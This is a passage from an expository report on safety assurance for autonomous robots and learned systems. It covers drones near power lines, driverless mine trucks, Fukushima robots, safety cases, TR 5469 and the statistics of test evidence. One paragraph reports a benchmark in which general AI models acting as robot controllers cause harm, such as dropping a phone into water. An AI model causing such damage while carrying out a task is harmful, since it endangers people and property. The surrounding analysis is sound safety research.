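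According to OHS Career's *Rio reviewing driverless derailment*, a driverless train belonging to the mining company Rio Tinto ran into stationary wagons about 80 kilometres from Karratha, Western Australia, damaging 22 wagons and three locomotives. Rio Tinto says nobody was hurt or in the immediate vicinity. The Mining and Energy Union says five people were working on equipment further down the line, and that the derailment may have contaminated local drinking water. The two accounts of where people were may both be true, since "immediate vicinity" doesn't specify a distance.

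Whether a failure cascades depends mostly on the state of the network. *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025) describes how operators in power grid control rooms check that the grid stays within its limits both with every element available and, typically, with any one missing. An overloaded line heats up and expands, and if nobody reduces its load in time, it disconnects automatically.

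Suppose three power lines supply a city, and each carries 60 megawatts but can carry up to 100. If a drone short-circuits one line, the other two carry 90 megawatts each and the city keeps its power. But if one line is already out for repair, the other two are already carrying 90 each, and short-circuiting one of them puts all 180 megawatts on the last line. That line disconnects too, and the city loses power. The drone makes the same mistake in both cases, and its cameras can't show whether another line is already out.

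The best action for a drone inspecting a power line can depend on the state of the network. Suppose flying closer to photograph a cracked insulator has a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending in contact with the line, and coming back another day costs £300. With all lines working, contact destroys a £20,000 drone, so the expected loss is £2 and the drone should fly closer. With one line out, contact also causes a blackout costing, say, £5 million. The expected loss is then over £500, so the drone should leave. The grid operator therefore has to tell whoever plans the flight about the state of the network.

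### Drones near power lines

Utilities use drones to look for damaged insulators, rust and trees growing too close to the wires. In 2018 the US utility Xcel Energy received permission to inspect transmission lines in Colorado with drones flying beyond the pilot's sight. The main uncertainties on such flights are the wind, the drone's position relative to thin wires, and the radio link. A remote pilot can normally override the drone, and its usual fallbacks are to hover, fly home or land.

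Landing can be the wrong choice for a drone. In 2022 a delivery drone from Wing, a sister company of Google, made a precautionary landing near Brisbane and came to rest on an 11,000-volt power line, temporarily cutting power to about 2,000 customers. That drone was delivering food, but inspection drones routinely fly close to such lines.

European aviation authorities judge such drone flights using the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA). JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities, released version 2.5 in *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) Main Body* (2024). The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, adopted it in *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025). Version 2.5 sets a target of fewer than one death per million flight hours among people on the ground who are not involved in the flight. For collisions with crewed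 aircraft, the target is fewer than one per 10 million flight hours where pilots mainly keep apart by looking out for each other, and fewer than one per billion where air traffic control separates them. EASA chose these values so that drones would pose no greater risk to third parties than crewed aviation does.

SORA has ten steps. In the example below, a drone inspects a line over farmland and past a village. The drone is 1.5 metres across and has a top speed of 30 metres per second.

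1. *Describe the operation.* The operator maps where the drone will fly, a margin for abnormal situations, and a buffer on the ground where it could crash.
2. *Find the ground risk.* A table combines the drone's size and top speed with the highest population density anywhere below. The village has fewer than 500 people per square kilometre, which gives class 5 out of 10.
3. *Reduce the ground risk.* A parachute of medium robustness lowers the class to 4. The operator then has to recalculate the buffer, because a parachute changes where the drone comes down.
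4. *Find the air risk.* The classes run from a, where crewed aircraft are practically absent, to d. Assume that this flight is in class b.
5. *Reduce the air risk*, for example by flying only at certain times.
6. *Plan how to avoid other aircraft.* At low heights, a class b drone mostly does this by descending quickly, which needs some thought when there is a power line underneath.
7. *Read off the assurance level.* A second table turns ground class 4 and air class b into level III on a scale from I to VI. EASA calls this the SAIL, for specific assurance and integrity level.
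8. *Contain the drone.* The operator examines the surrounding area as far as the drone could fly in three minutes at top speed, here 5.4 kilometres, and shows that the drone is unlikely to escape into it.
9. *Meet the safety objectives.* There are 17, covering matters such as design, maintenance, training and human error. A higher SAIL demands better measures and stronger proof.
10. *Assemble the evidence* for the authority.

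The same drone needs very different evidence depending on what is below it. The table assumes air class b and no parachute.

| People per km² at the most crowded point | Ground class | SAIL | Evidence for the design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area closed to uninvolved people | 1 | II | Designer's statement may be enough |
| Under 5 | 3 | II | Designer's statement may be enough |
| Under 50 | 4 | III | Designer's statement may be enough |
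| Under 500 | 5 | IV | Verification report from EASA |
| Under 5,000 | 6 | V | Type certificate from EASA |
| Under 50,000 | 7 | VI | Type certificate from EASA |
| Over 50,000 | 8 | Outside SORA | Rules for certified aircraft |

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose a falling drone kills everyone in an area of 60 square metres. With 50 people per square kilometre, that area contains 0.003 people on average, so the drone can go out of control about once in 3,000 flight hours and still meet the target of one death per million hours. With 5,000 people per square kilometre, it can do so only about once in 300,000 hours.

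The maker of a learned system could measure a rate of once in 3,000 hours, since a hundred drones flying five hours a day cover that many hours in six days. The gap between the level of safety that learning methods can demonstrate and the level required is therefore much narrower over farmland than beside a factory workbench, because most of the protection comes from the ground being empty.

In a 2024 consultation on drones for high-risk operations, EASA received 106 comments. In several, respondents objected that the probability limit of 10⁻⁸ for catastrophic failures at SAIL VI, the highest assurance level, was arbitrary and overly conservative compared with crewed aviation. EASA answered that the limit is consistent with SORA's overall target.

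A more basic limitation of SORA for inspection work is that it leaves out damage to critical infrastructure. EASA calls for a separate assessment with the infrastructure's operator because this damage is hard to quantify and countries differ in how sensitive they are to it. A drone over empty moorland could therefore need only SAIL II while flying beside the only power line that supplies a city. That low level would be correct for the risk to people below, but it would not account for the risk of a blackout.

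### Driverless trucks in mines

Mining companies such as BHP and Fortescue run driverless haul trucks in the iron ore mines of Western Australia. Few people are around, but the trucks share the roads with graders, water carts and service vehicles that have drivers. The uncertainties include where those vehicles are going, how much grip the road has and whether the radio network will keep working. The usual fallback is to stop. Operators direct the trucks from control rooms on site or in Perth. The state's mining regulator told the trade publication Fully Loaded that it is critical for someone to verify local conditions.

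*Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021), from Western Australia's workplace safety regulator, WorkSafe WA, describes a near miss in which the fallback itself led to people being put in danger. Two trucks at a mine stopped, as designed, when a communications trailer failed and network coverage shrank. The mine sent two operators to recover them manually, and both trucks unexpectedly drove forward as the operators were trying to board. As in the factory accidents, a machine that had stopped was not necessarily safe to approach.

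WorkSafe WA recommends that mines define the states in which people may approach a truck and make those states recognisable in the field. It also recommends that mines assess the risks before letting staff override safety controls, and that they consider moving stranded trucks by remote control or having them follow another vehicle, neither of which requires anyone to climb aboard.

A different gap in information led to a collision on a night shift. A control-room operator told a truck to turn right at an intersection that existed in the control system but had no sign or marking on the ground. According to WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226*, the driver of an oncoming water cart didn't know the truck's path, and the two vehicles collided. A better perception network in the truck might have helped a little, but a signpost at the intersection would have cost less.

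Two collisions in early 2019 involved only driverless trucks and injured nobody. At Fortescue's Christmas Creek mine, one truck backed into another. Mining Magazine's *Autonomous truck collision at Fortescue's Christmas Creek* reported that the company insisted its autonomous haulage system had not failed. At BHP's Jimblebar mine, two trucks travelling at 14 and 27 kilometres per hour lost traction after heavy rain and collided. At 27 kilometres per hour, a truck that can brake at 30 percent of the acceleration of gravity stops in about 10 metres. If mud cuts that to 5 percent, the truck needs about 57 metres. A stop command is of limited use when the tyres cannot grip the ground, and rain affects every truck in the pit at once.

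The safety standard for such machines is ISO 17757, *Earth-moving machinery and mining* (ISO, 2019), which was reviewed and confirmed in 2024. Much of its approach dates from the first edition (ISO, 2017), which keeps driverless machines inside an *autonomous operating zone*, with barriers or electronic systems that control who and what enters. Every machine must have a means of stopping it from a safe distance. If there is a remote supervisor system, the operator needs an *all-stop* that halts every machine they control. Where the risk assessment shows a need, people on the ground get a separate device that halts machines within a certain range. After either kind of stop, a machine may move again only when an operator intervenes. In *approach mode*, a machine can't move without action by someone on board. According to ISO (2019), the second edition mainly added requirements on electromagnetic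 interference, adapted the brake and steering tests to driverless operation, and expanded the information on cybersecurity.

SORA and ISO 17757 both tie safety to a particular place, but in different ways. SORA starts with one numerical target for deaths and uses it to determine the evidence needed to operate over a given area. The 2017 text of ISO 17757 has no comparable target. It requires the site to reduce every identified risk to an acceptable level, and refers to the usual performance levels for safety-related controls. SORA protects people who are not involved in the operation and leaves those who have agreed to take part to the operator's own procedures, whereas in a mine nearly everyone at risk is a worker.

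Each method has a feature that would improve the other. A mine could use a target that becomes stricter as more people enter the zone. A drone operator could use an approach mode, because someone has to pick up the drone after it lands.

### Robots that may not come back

Three reactors melted down at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan in 2011. The plant's owner, TEPCO, sends robots into areas where a person could receive a fatal dose of radiation within minutes. Nobody knows in advance exactly where the debris lies, whether a path is passable or how long the electronics will last. Operators steer the robots remotely and can override any automatic function as long as the connection works.

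TEPCO has lost several robots inside the damaged reactors at Fukushima Daiichi. In April 2015 a snake-like robot got stuck in the containment vessel of reactor 1 after about 10 metres, and TEPCO cut its cable and left it there. In February 2017 TEPCO pulled a robot out of reactor 2 after about two hours, when radiation began to degrade its camera image. A week later a tracked robot got stuck in the same reactor before reaching its goal, and it was also left inside. In September 2024 cameras failed on a device meant to collect melted fuel. TEPCO withdrew the device, replaced the cameras and retrieved a sample of about 0.7 grams that November.

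These machines were remote-controlled, but an AI-controlled robot would face the same choice between stopping and retreating when something goes wrong. A robot that stops inside the reactor harms nobody, but it may be lost and may block the next robot sent in. The useful fallback is to retreat, which the robot has to start while it is still able to get out.

The robot has to turn back earlier when the dose rate is uncertain. Suppose its camera fails after a dose of 1,000 grays (a unit of absorbed radiation), and the robot needs an hour to get out. If the dose rate is 50 grays an hour, it can work for 19 hours before turning back. If the rate could be as high as 200 grays an hour, it has to turn back after four hours. Measuring the rate early in the mission may gain more working time than a more radiation-tolerant camera would.

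### Four ways to involve a person

Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, propose a general answer to how much such robots should decide for themselves. They argue that AI copes with variation resembling its training data but not with cascading failures and genuine surprises, so its autonomy should have limits. They distinguish four modes of oversight:

- **Human out of the loop.** The system acts without routine human involvement, inside fixed safety constraints. This suits tasks where people are too slow, such as balancing a grid within milliseconds.
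- **Human on the loop.** The system acts by itself while a person watches and can interrupt it. This suits steady operation and routine inspection.
- **Human in the loop.** The system can't carry out a high-impact action until a person approves it. This suits restoring a service after a failure.
- **Human in command.** People set the goals, limits and rules for escalation. This suits crises that involve political or ethical choices.

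Their assignment to sectors follows a similar pattern throughout. Robots that inspect energy, water and digital infrastructure work under supervision, with human approval for decisions that affect safety or service and human command for large outages. Transport and agriculture are similar. Hospitals are stricter, with human approval as the default. Space, subsea and other harsh environments are looser, with full automation or supervision for routine work, because communication is slow and people often can't intervene.

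Sharma and Pursiainen support their proposal with argument and earlier literature, but they report no trial showing that one mode leads to fewer accidents than another. They also give no threshold at which a routine decision becomes a high-consequence one. They accept that a robot may need to switch between modes, which seems right, since the same drone could photograph an insulator under supervision but need approval to touch it. They warn that a stream of alerts can overload the person in charge.

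The harder problem is getting an answer in time. Mussi and colleagues use the term *last time to decide* for the deadline minus the time an action needs to take effect. If a drone has 15 minutes of battery left, needs eight to fly home and must land with three in reserve, the last time to decide is four minutes away. In the earlier queueing example, a supervisor with ten robots took three and a half minutes on average just to get to a question, so many answers would come too late. A robot that waits for approval therefore needs a default action, chosen in advance, for when none arrives. The mine's trucks had a default action for a lost connection, and it still led to a near miss.

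### The risk of the job by hand

Withdrawing a robot as a precaution can mean sending a person instead. If a drone does not fly because of gusty wind, somebody may have to climb the tower or inspect the line from a helicopter. A fair comparison between flying and not flying has to include the risk to that person.

The table compares two rules for an inspection robot, using invented figures. A person climbs whenever the robot stops before finishing an inspection, and each climb has a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing the climber.

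| | Ordinary rule | Stricter rule |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths the robot causes, per million jobs | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Jobs on which the robot gives up | 2% | 20% |
| Climbers killed, per million jobs | 0.20 | 2.00 |
| Total deaths per million jobs | 0.30 | 2.05 |

The stricter rule halves the risk from the robot but makes the job overall nearly seven times as deadly. An authority that assessed only the risk from the robot would approve the wrong rule. Recovering a stranded robot would add to the risk to people, as it did at the mine.

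The climber is trained and paid, but the robot might fall on a passer-by who is neither. HSE's upper limit on risk to the public is a tenth of its limit for workers, so one could give a passer-by's death ten times the weight of a worker's. Even if all the robot's victims were passers-by, the stricter rule would still be worse in this example, at 2.5 against 1.2. The answer could easily change if the manual job were less dangerous.

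An operator can also misuse the argument by comparing the robot with the most dangerous way of doing the job. The comparison should include the manual job only if somebody would do it. Instead of flying in a gale, the operator may be able to wait until tomorrow, and a mine can tow a stranded truck or drive it remotely. No employer would send a person where the robot goes inside a damaged reactor, so withdrawing the robot would delay the work by months but would not lead to deaths.

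## Evidence that a learned system is safe enough before use

Comparing a robot with a climber requires a figure for how often the robot causes harm, and engineers have to justify that figure before the robot has ever done the job. They usually do this in a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. Test reports can supply evidence, but the safety case must also explain why a robot that passes those tests would be safe. Writing the argument down lets critics identify any step that fails.

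### A small safety case

Suppose a company wants to run a wheeled robot in a warehouse. A conventional laser scanner near the floor stops the robot when something is in its path. A neural network checks camera images for people the scanner can't detect, such as someone leaning out from behind a pallet, and slows the robot to a crawl when it finds one. The figures below are invented.

The *claim* is that the robot hits and injures someone less than once in a million operating hours. The *operating domain* is twelve mapped aisles with a dry, level floor and normal lighting, where the robot travels at no more than 1.2 metres per second and only trained staff are present. The engineering consultancy Exponent (2026) gives a similar example of a mobile robot that its maker has validated for a mapped warehouse aisle but not for loading docks or construction sites. The claim depends on five *sub-claims*,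 each with its own evidence and remaining doubt.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The robot stops within 0.75 metres from full speed | 50 measured stops with a full load and worn brakes | Oil or plastic wrap on the floor |
| The scanner stops the robot for anyone standing in its path | PL d certificate, tests on site | People sitting on a pallet, above the beam |
| The network detects at least 99.9 percent of the people the scanner can't | 3,000 staged entries without a miss | Actors may not move like tired staff |
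| The robot stops when it leaves its operating domain | Tests with lamps off and with a wrong map | One dead lamp between two light sensors |
| Nobody changes the robot without repeating the affected tests | Written update procedure | A supplier may alter a camera without notice |

A reviewer can test the argument by looking for an injury that could happen even if all five sub-claims are true. In this case, the scanner covers only the robot's path, so the robot could turn and pin someone beside it against a rack. The company needs another sub-claim about turning, and probably another scanner.

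Safety engineers call a reason why an argument might fail a *defeater*. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) provides templates for recording defeaters in a safety case. The project held two workshops on them with people from Britain's Ministry of Defence and outside experts from the United States and Germany. If a safety case lists no defeaters, it is usually because nobody looked for them. If the defeater concerns people sitting on pallets, the company could address it by adding a beam at waist height. It could also forbid sitting on pallets, but that would replace the original doubt with one about whether staff obey.

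### The machine-learning part

The sub-claim about the camera network is the hardest to support. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the work for such a component into six stages:

1. *Scope.* The team works out how much of the system's safety depends on the network. A scanner that also detects people reduces the network's share. If a person is supposed to step in when the network fails, the team has to allow for people's tendency to trust automation too much.
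2. *Requirements.* The team translates the safety requirement into something it can measure in the network's output. In a road example, a car must identify pedestrians at a crossing from 50 metres away. This becomes a rule that any box the network draws around a pedestrian may be at most 10 percent larger, in any dimension, than the smallest box that contains the whole person.
3. *Data.* The team collects separate data for training, internal tests and verification, and shows that the data cover the operating domain.
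4. *Learning.* Developers train the network and test it themselves.
5. *Verification.* Other people test it on data the developers have never seen. Developers who knew the verification images might fix those images instead of the general problem.
6. *Deployment.* The team installs the network in the robot, predicts which wrong outputs it will produce and designs the rest of the robot to tolerate them. It also monitors whether assumptions such as good light still hold.

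The translation into requirements is easy to get wrong. The rule about boxes covers only the boxes the network draws, so the network can miss a pedestrian without breaking it. The team also needs a limit on missed people. Mathematical proofs about a network can be similarly misleading. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a proof that the answer for one image stays the same if no pixel value changes by more than 0.06, from which a user can learn little about how the network copes with rain.

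*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents a safety case of this kind for a network that detects pedestrians for a car's emergency brake. The AMLAS process results in 34 pieces of safety evidence, which is a lot of work for one component.

AMLAS takes the system's risk target as an input and doesn't determine how safe the system must be. For a warehouse robot, that target would come from the standards and the risk assessment. AMLAS focuses mainly on networks that learn from labelled examples and then stay fixed, so it fits a person detector better than a policy whose actions change its later inputs. The most important gap concerns testing away from the real robot. Hawkins and colleagues require evidence that the test environment represents the real one, but they don't develop that part of the argument.

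### Harm without a fault

In the warehouse example from the first section, the robot drove into an aisle it couldn't see properly, even though every layer worked as intended on the input it had. Classical functional safety has trouble with such cases because it concentrates on faults. ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, addresses them under the name *safety of the intended functionality* (SOTIF), which covers harm caused by the limits of a system's performance rather than by faults.

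Exponent describes a process in which a team defines where the system should work, identifies the scenarios there that matter most for safety, and measures how well the system performs in them. The team then improves the system or narrows its operating domain, and repeats the process. For the warehouse robot, the team might find that the network fails to detect staff in yellow vests in front of yellow racking. An analysis of camera failures would miss this problem because the camera is working correctly. The company could retrain the network, repaint the racking or remove that aisle from the operating domain. Repainting is probably the cheapest option and certainly the easiest to verify.

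ISO 21448 was written for road vehicles. Its method also works well for warehouse robots, but robot makers can't reuse the lists of scenarios that carmakers have built up over years.

### AI inside a safety function, or guarded by one

Functional safety standards have traditionally kept AI out of important safety functions. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) interprets IEC 61508-3 as not recommending AI at SIL 2 or above, because AI may make software harder to understand, predict, verify and test. This advice applies to an industrial robot's protective stop, the most important safety function when people are nearby, because its default level is SIL 2.

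In January 2024, ISO and IEC published the technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, better known as TR 5469. A technical report gives guidance rather than mandatory requirements, as the certification company Nemko explains. The identical Indian edition, published by the Bureau of Indian Standards in 2024, contains an example of a scheme that classifies AI in two ways.

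One way to classify AI technology is by how well engineers can assure its safety. They can develop and review *Class I* technology, such as a simple linear formula whose parameters an engineer sets by hand, using existing safety standards. For *Class II*, existing standards cover only part of the work, but engineers can identify other methods for the rest. For *Class III*, no suitable methods are known. The software libraries under a neural network may be Class I, while the trained model is more likely to be Class II or III.

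The scheme also classifies AI by its role. The examples in the last column apply the levels to the warehouse robot.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Can make decisions in the safety system | A network triggers the protective stop |
| A2 | Works in the safety system without making its decisions | A network checks the scanner's window for dirt |
| B1 | Helps only in development, but the resulting function can decide | A learning tool produces a stopping rule that engineers install as fixed code |
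| B2 | Helps only in development, and the function doesn't decide | A tool helps to design a dirt warning |
| C | Is outside the safety function but affects it indirectly | A network plans routes that bring the robot near fewer people |
| D | Is outside it and segregated, with no effect on it | A network reads pallet labels |

At level D, existing standards are enough for every class of technology. At levels A1 to C, Class II technology needs additional requirements, and the scheme offers no known way to reduce the risk of Class III technology sufficiently.

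The camera network in the small safety case belongs at A1 because the company's claim fails if the network misses people behind pallets. The company might prefer level C, since the scanner is the official safety device and the network only slows the robot, but that level is for AI whose failure isn't critical to keeping the risk acceptable.

The boundary between levels C and D is also not always clear. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) describes an AI system that forecasts how leaking hydrogen spreads while a ship takes on fuel. A conventional emergency shutdown works independently of the AI, which the paper classifies as level D. However, the forecast is meant to let operators act early and avoid the shutdown, and TR 5469 gives, as an example of level C, a technique that changes how often a safety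 system has to act. The shutdown's independence is valuable because the forecast of hydrogen concentration was off by about 0.018 on average. If that is a share of the air by volume, the error is 1.8 percentage points, while hydrogen becomes flammable at 4 percent.

The same problem affects the most common design for learned robots, a trained policy behind a certified scanner. The policy influences how often people end up in front of the scanner, which suggests level C. The scheme has no solution for a Class III policy at that level. A designer could reasonably argue for level D by rating the stop function as if someone were always in the way, because the policy could not then increase the demand on it. This argument covers only hazards that the scanner detects.

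For AI that does affect safety, TR 5469 describes three designs: a conventional back-up that takes over when a monitor detects trouble, a supervisor that restricts the AI to safe actions, and several AI models that vote. In *Functional Safety and AI technologies*, a set of slides on a 2022 draft, Egawa and Mariani (2022) reserve voting for cases where neither of the other designs is possible. They also list ways to stop the models from sharing mistakes, including using different development teams, labelling rules, training data, sensors and hardware, none of which is achieved by changing only the random starting weights.

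A successor that sets requirements, the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, is still in development as of October 2026. For now, a maker who puts a network inside a safety function has guidance to follow but no finished standard to meet. Part 1 contains requirements for use alongside existing functional safety standards, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*. Part 2 gives guidance, and Part 3 gives examples. A joint group of AI and functional safety experts is writing the series, according to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*. ISO/IEC registered Part 1 as a project in May 2024, and the comment period on the committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's project record. Flehmig and colleagues still describe the series as a committee draft.

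### How many hours without an accident

Why not just run the robot and count? If dangerous failures happen at a constant rate λ, the probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). Suppose a trial ends without a failure. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95 percent confidence is the one that would produce such a clean trial only 5 percent of the time:

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05)/T ≈ 3/T

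The trial therefore needs about 3 million hours without a dangerous failure to show that the rate is below one per million hours. The table gives the figures for the upper limit of each performance level.

| Limit, failures per hour | Hours without a failure | Time for 1,000 robots running continuously |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ (PL a) | 30,000 | 30 hours |
| 10⁻⁵ (PL b) | 300,000 | 12.5 days |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ (PL c) | 1 million | 42 days |
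| 10⁻⁶ (PL d) | 3 million | 125 days |
| 10⁻⁷ (PL e) | 30 million | 3.4 years |

A company with ten robots would need 34 years to reach 3 million hours of operation. If nothing dangerous happened during Neuromeka's run of 5 hours and 10 minutes, that run supports only the claim that the rate of dangerous failures is below 0.58 per hour, or one every 1.7 hours. A thousand harmless hours, roughly what the humanoids at ZhaoFeng had worked, would support a rate below one every 330 hours.

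A robot that only just meets the limit would almost certainly fail the trial. If its true failure rate is half the limit, it has a 22 percent chance of completing 3 million hours without a failure. Even at a tenth of the limit, the chance is only 74 percent. The trial can continue after one dangerous failure, but the required total rises to 4.7 million hours, or 198 days for the same fleet.

Nobody runs a new safety relay for 3 million hours, because its failure rate comes from data on its parts, and manufacturers have often used very similar parts in large numbers for years. A newly trained network has no such history, so it is reasonable to demand longer testing than a relay gets.

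The trial also exposes people to the robot before the company has the evidence that it is safe enough. The company would at least discover a very unsafe robot early. If each robot failed dangerously once in 10,000 hours on average, a fleet of 1,000 would have its first dangerous failure after about ten hours on average. The company can run those hours behind a fence, but it would then observe few of the encounters with people that the safety case must cover.

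### From one decision to one hour

A detector that decides ten times a second must err less than about 3 times in 100 billion decisions to stay below one dangerous error in a million hours, if the errors are independent and each one is dangerous. Conformal methods commonly allow error rates of 1 to 5 percent. At 1 percent, the detector would make 360 errors an hour, 360 million times the limit.

Most of the gap comes from counting every wrong frame as a separate accident, so it does not rule out learned detectors. The table starts from the 1 percent figure and applies the usual counterarguments to the warehouse robot example, using invented inputs.

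| Reply | Assumption | Errors per hour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 percent of 36,000 decisions are wrong | 360 |
| Errors cluster, so count people instead of frames | 10 people enter an hour, and the network misses 1 percent | 0.1 |
| The scanner is a separate layer | It fails to detect 1 person in 200 | 0.0005 |
| Few misses are dangerous | 1 in 100 ends in a collision | 0.000005 |
| Engineers can test the rare cases on purpose | The network misses at most 0.1 percent of people the scanner can't detect | 0.0000005 |

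The last figure is half the limit, and the only large test supporting it consists of 3,000 staged entries. The other reductions depend on assumptions that need justification.

*Clustering* also has a disadvantage. Hawkins and colleagues describe a detector that can't be relied on for each frame, so it takes the majority result over several frames to reach 80 percent accuracy. If a network is right 80 percent of the time and its errors are independent, a majority over five frames is right 94 percent of the time. If a pallet hides a person in all five frames, the majority is no better than a single frame.

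Multiplying the layers' miss rates gives the correct joint rate only if the layers fail independently. Suppose the scanner misses 1 person in 200 and the network misses 1 in 1,000. Multiplying gives one joint miss in 200,000 entries. But if the people the scanner misses are mostly half-hidden, the network might miss 1 in 10 of them, and the true rate would be 1 in 2,000. The table therefore uses the network's miss rate for the people the scanner can't detect. Machine builders know this problem from hardware, where a single event can disable several channels. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* lists resistance to these *common-cause failures* as one of the inputs to a performance level.

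*How often a miss is dangerous* is the least reliable number in the table, because warehouses rarely record misses that hurt nobody. If 1 miss in 20 ends in a collision instead of 1 in 100, and the scanner fails to detect 1 person in 50 instead of 1 in 200, there is one collision in 100,000 hours, which is ten times the limit. Both changes are plausible in a real warehouse.

*Testing rare cases on purpose* saves the most time. At ten entries an hour, a robot would need 60,000 hours of normal work to encounter 3,000 people whom its scanner can't detect. Actors could stage those 3,000 entries in 75 hours, at 40 an hour. But the engineers have to know which cases to stage. TR 5469 recommends checking that the test data include every scenario from the hazard analysis and all reasonable variations of it, that there are enough varied examples, and that small changes to an example don't change the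 result. These checks can't find a hazard that the analysis missed.

### Simulation, injected faults and staged trials

A simulator makes 3 million test hours easy to get, since 3,000 copies running at 100 times real speed would finish in ten hours without injuring anyone. It also provides the exact position of every person, which saves labelling and avoids measurement errors. The results are useful only if the simulated warehouse resembles the real one. Hawkins and colleagues note that simulators often handle sensor noise badly, such as reflections in a laser scanner, and that friction from worn parts is very difficult to simulate. A robot that maps its surroundings can behave very differently in simulation and in a real building.

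Two of the failure detectors discussed earlier give an idea of how much results can differ between simulation and a real robot. On unfamiliar tasks, *SAFE* scored 14 percentage points lower on a real arm than in simulation, and the setting that worked best for Lee and Har in simulation was far too strong for their real arm. The real tasks were different from the simulated ones, so the use of simulation doesn't explain the whole difference. Still, anyone who had approved either detector on its simulated results would have expected it to work better on the real arm than it did.

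Matching the real failure rate would not be enough either. Suppose a team stages the same 100 scenes in the simulator and on the warehouse floor, and the robot fails in ten of them each time. If only three scenes produce failures in both, the simulator gives the correct failure rate but misses seven of the ten real failures. A team that uses it to find hazards should compare the results scene by scene. TR 5469 recommends checking a simulator against real tests and asking whether it can reveal the faults in question.

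More simulated hours can't make up for narrow data. The study by Thumm and colleagues simulated 265 billion placements of a person relative to the arm, but the recorded movements came from very few people. The simulation can only include movements that were recorded, so it would leave out tripping if no one tripped in the recordings.

In *fault injection*, engineers deliberately introduce faults and check whether the robot still reaches a safe state. They might freeze a camera image, delay a signal, or change individual weights in the network to imitate a memory error. TR 5469 cites research in which deep networks were not very vulnerable to *soft errors*, random changes to stored data. This is encouraging for hardware faults, but it doesn't measure what an intact network fails to recognise. Results for one type of fault also may not apply to another. Neuromeka's added checks, for example,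 caught nearly all the staged cable faults but missed more than a fifth of the soldering failures.

Staged trials with the real robot are the most realistic tests and the slowest. How much a few trials can show depends on what they measure. If 20 stops from the same speed all take between 0.43 and 0.47 metres, a stop of 0.75 metres under the same conditions is very unlikely, because braking follows simple physics and each measurement shows how much room is left. But if 20 people step out from behind a pallet and the network detects all 20, its miss rate could still be as high as 14 percent at 95 percent confidence, and the detections don't show how close the network came to missing anyone.

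### Benchmarks of physical common sense

Robots increasingly use large general models to plan their tasks, and researchers use benchmarks to test whether these models understand physical danger. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) describes one such benchmark, ASIMOV-2.0, which has three parts. In one, a model estimates how likely and how severe an injury is. In another, it has to respect the limits of a particular robot, for example by not choosing an object heavier than its payload limit of 10 kilograms per arm. In the third, it watches videos and has to recognise the risk. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues based the tests on real injury reports and operational safety constraints (*ASIMOV Benchmarkv2*). Waiting for reports of accidents with AI-controlled robots would yield little data, and people would be injured in the meantime.

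Published scores mostly compare models with each other. Labellerr's *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6*, a vendor's blog post, relays the claim that Google's robotics models outperformed a general Gemini model on scenarios based on injury reports, by 6 percent in text and 10 percent in video. A 10 percent gain could mean a rise from 50 to 55 percent or from 90 to 99 percent, which are very different levels of risk.

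The next version came out in July 2026. In *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, Hansen and Xu (2026) write that the model stops a humanoid robot when a person is nearby and lets it resume only once the area is clear, but they give no miss rate. They do give figures for tracking a task. The model sorted video frames into the correct one of five stages of progress 57.4 percent of the time. It identified the moment of a critical event, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3 percent accuracy and an average timing error of 0.96 seconds. In that time, an arm moving at 1 metre per second travels almost a metre. In the model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), Google DeepMind tells users not to use the model for safety-critical work where a malfunction could foreseeably cause injury or property damage. This sensible restriction rules out relying on the model to protect people in a warehouse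 aisle.

Even a perfect benchmark score would be weak evidence about rare failures. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,632 tasks in 844 visual scenarios. By the rule used above for hours, a model that made no mistakes on them would have shown an error rate below about 1 in 545. Strictly, that limit applies only to tasks drawn from the same source, and warehouse tasks are not. Benchmarks are better at showing that something is wrong, because one serious error, such as handing a hot cup of coffee to a child, is enough to reject a model without 3 million hours of testing.

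*LEASH* (2026) tests six current general models, among them GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, as robot controllers and finds serious safety risks. In one example, a robot controlled by Claude Opus 5.5 drops a phone into water. *LEASH* also proposes checks on the task, each action and each irreversible step, and reports that they reduced harm for all six models in simulation and on physical robots. But the checks use another AI model and share one safety policy with the planner, so a mistake in that policy could get past all of them. In a safety case, they would count as another learned component that needs evidence, rather than as an independent layer.

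### When the model changes

Suppose the warehouse company finds that its network sometimes misses people in yellow vests, so it adds 5,000 images of yellow vests and retrains the network. Training adjusts the same weights that the network uses to detect people half-hidden by pallets, so the new network may detect more people in vests but miss more people behind pallets. The 3,000 staged entries tested the old network, so they don't show how reliably the new one detects people. In ordinary safety software, engineers usually design each safeguard so that they can test it separately. TR 5469 warns that they can't do this with training data, because data added to reduce one risk can affect the measures against others.

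Hawkins and colleagues therefore require the whole deployment stage to be repeated for every update. Frequent updates leave too little time to gather enough evidence from operating hours. If a company with 1,000 robots releases a new network every 30 days, each version runs for at most 720,000 hours, which is enough to demonstrate a failure rate no better than about 4 per million hours. Demonstrating a rate of one per million hours before the next release would take about 4,200 robots.

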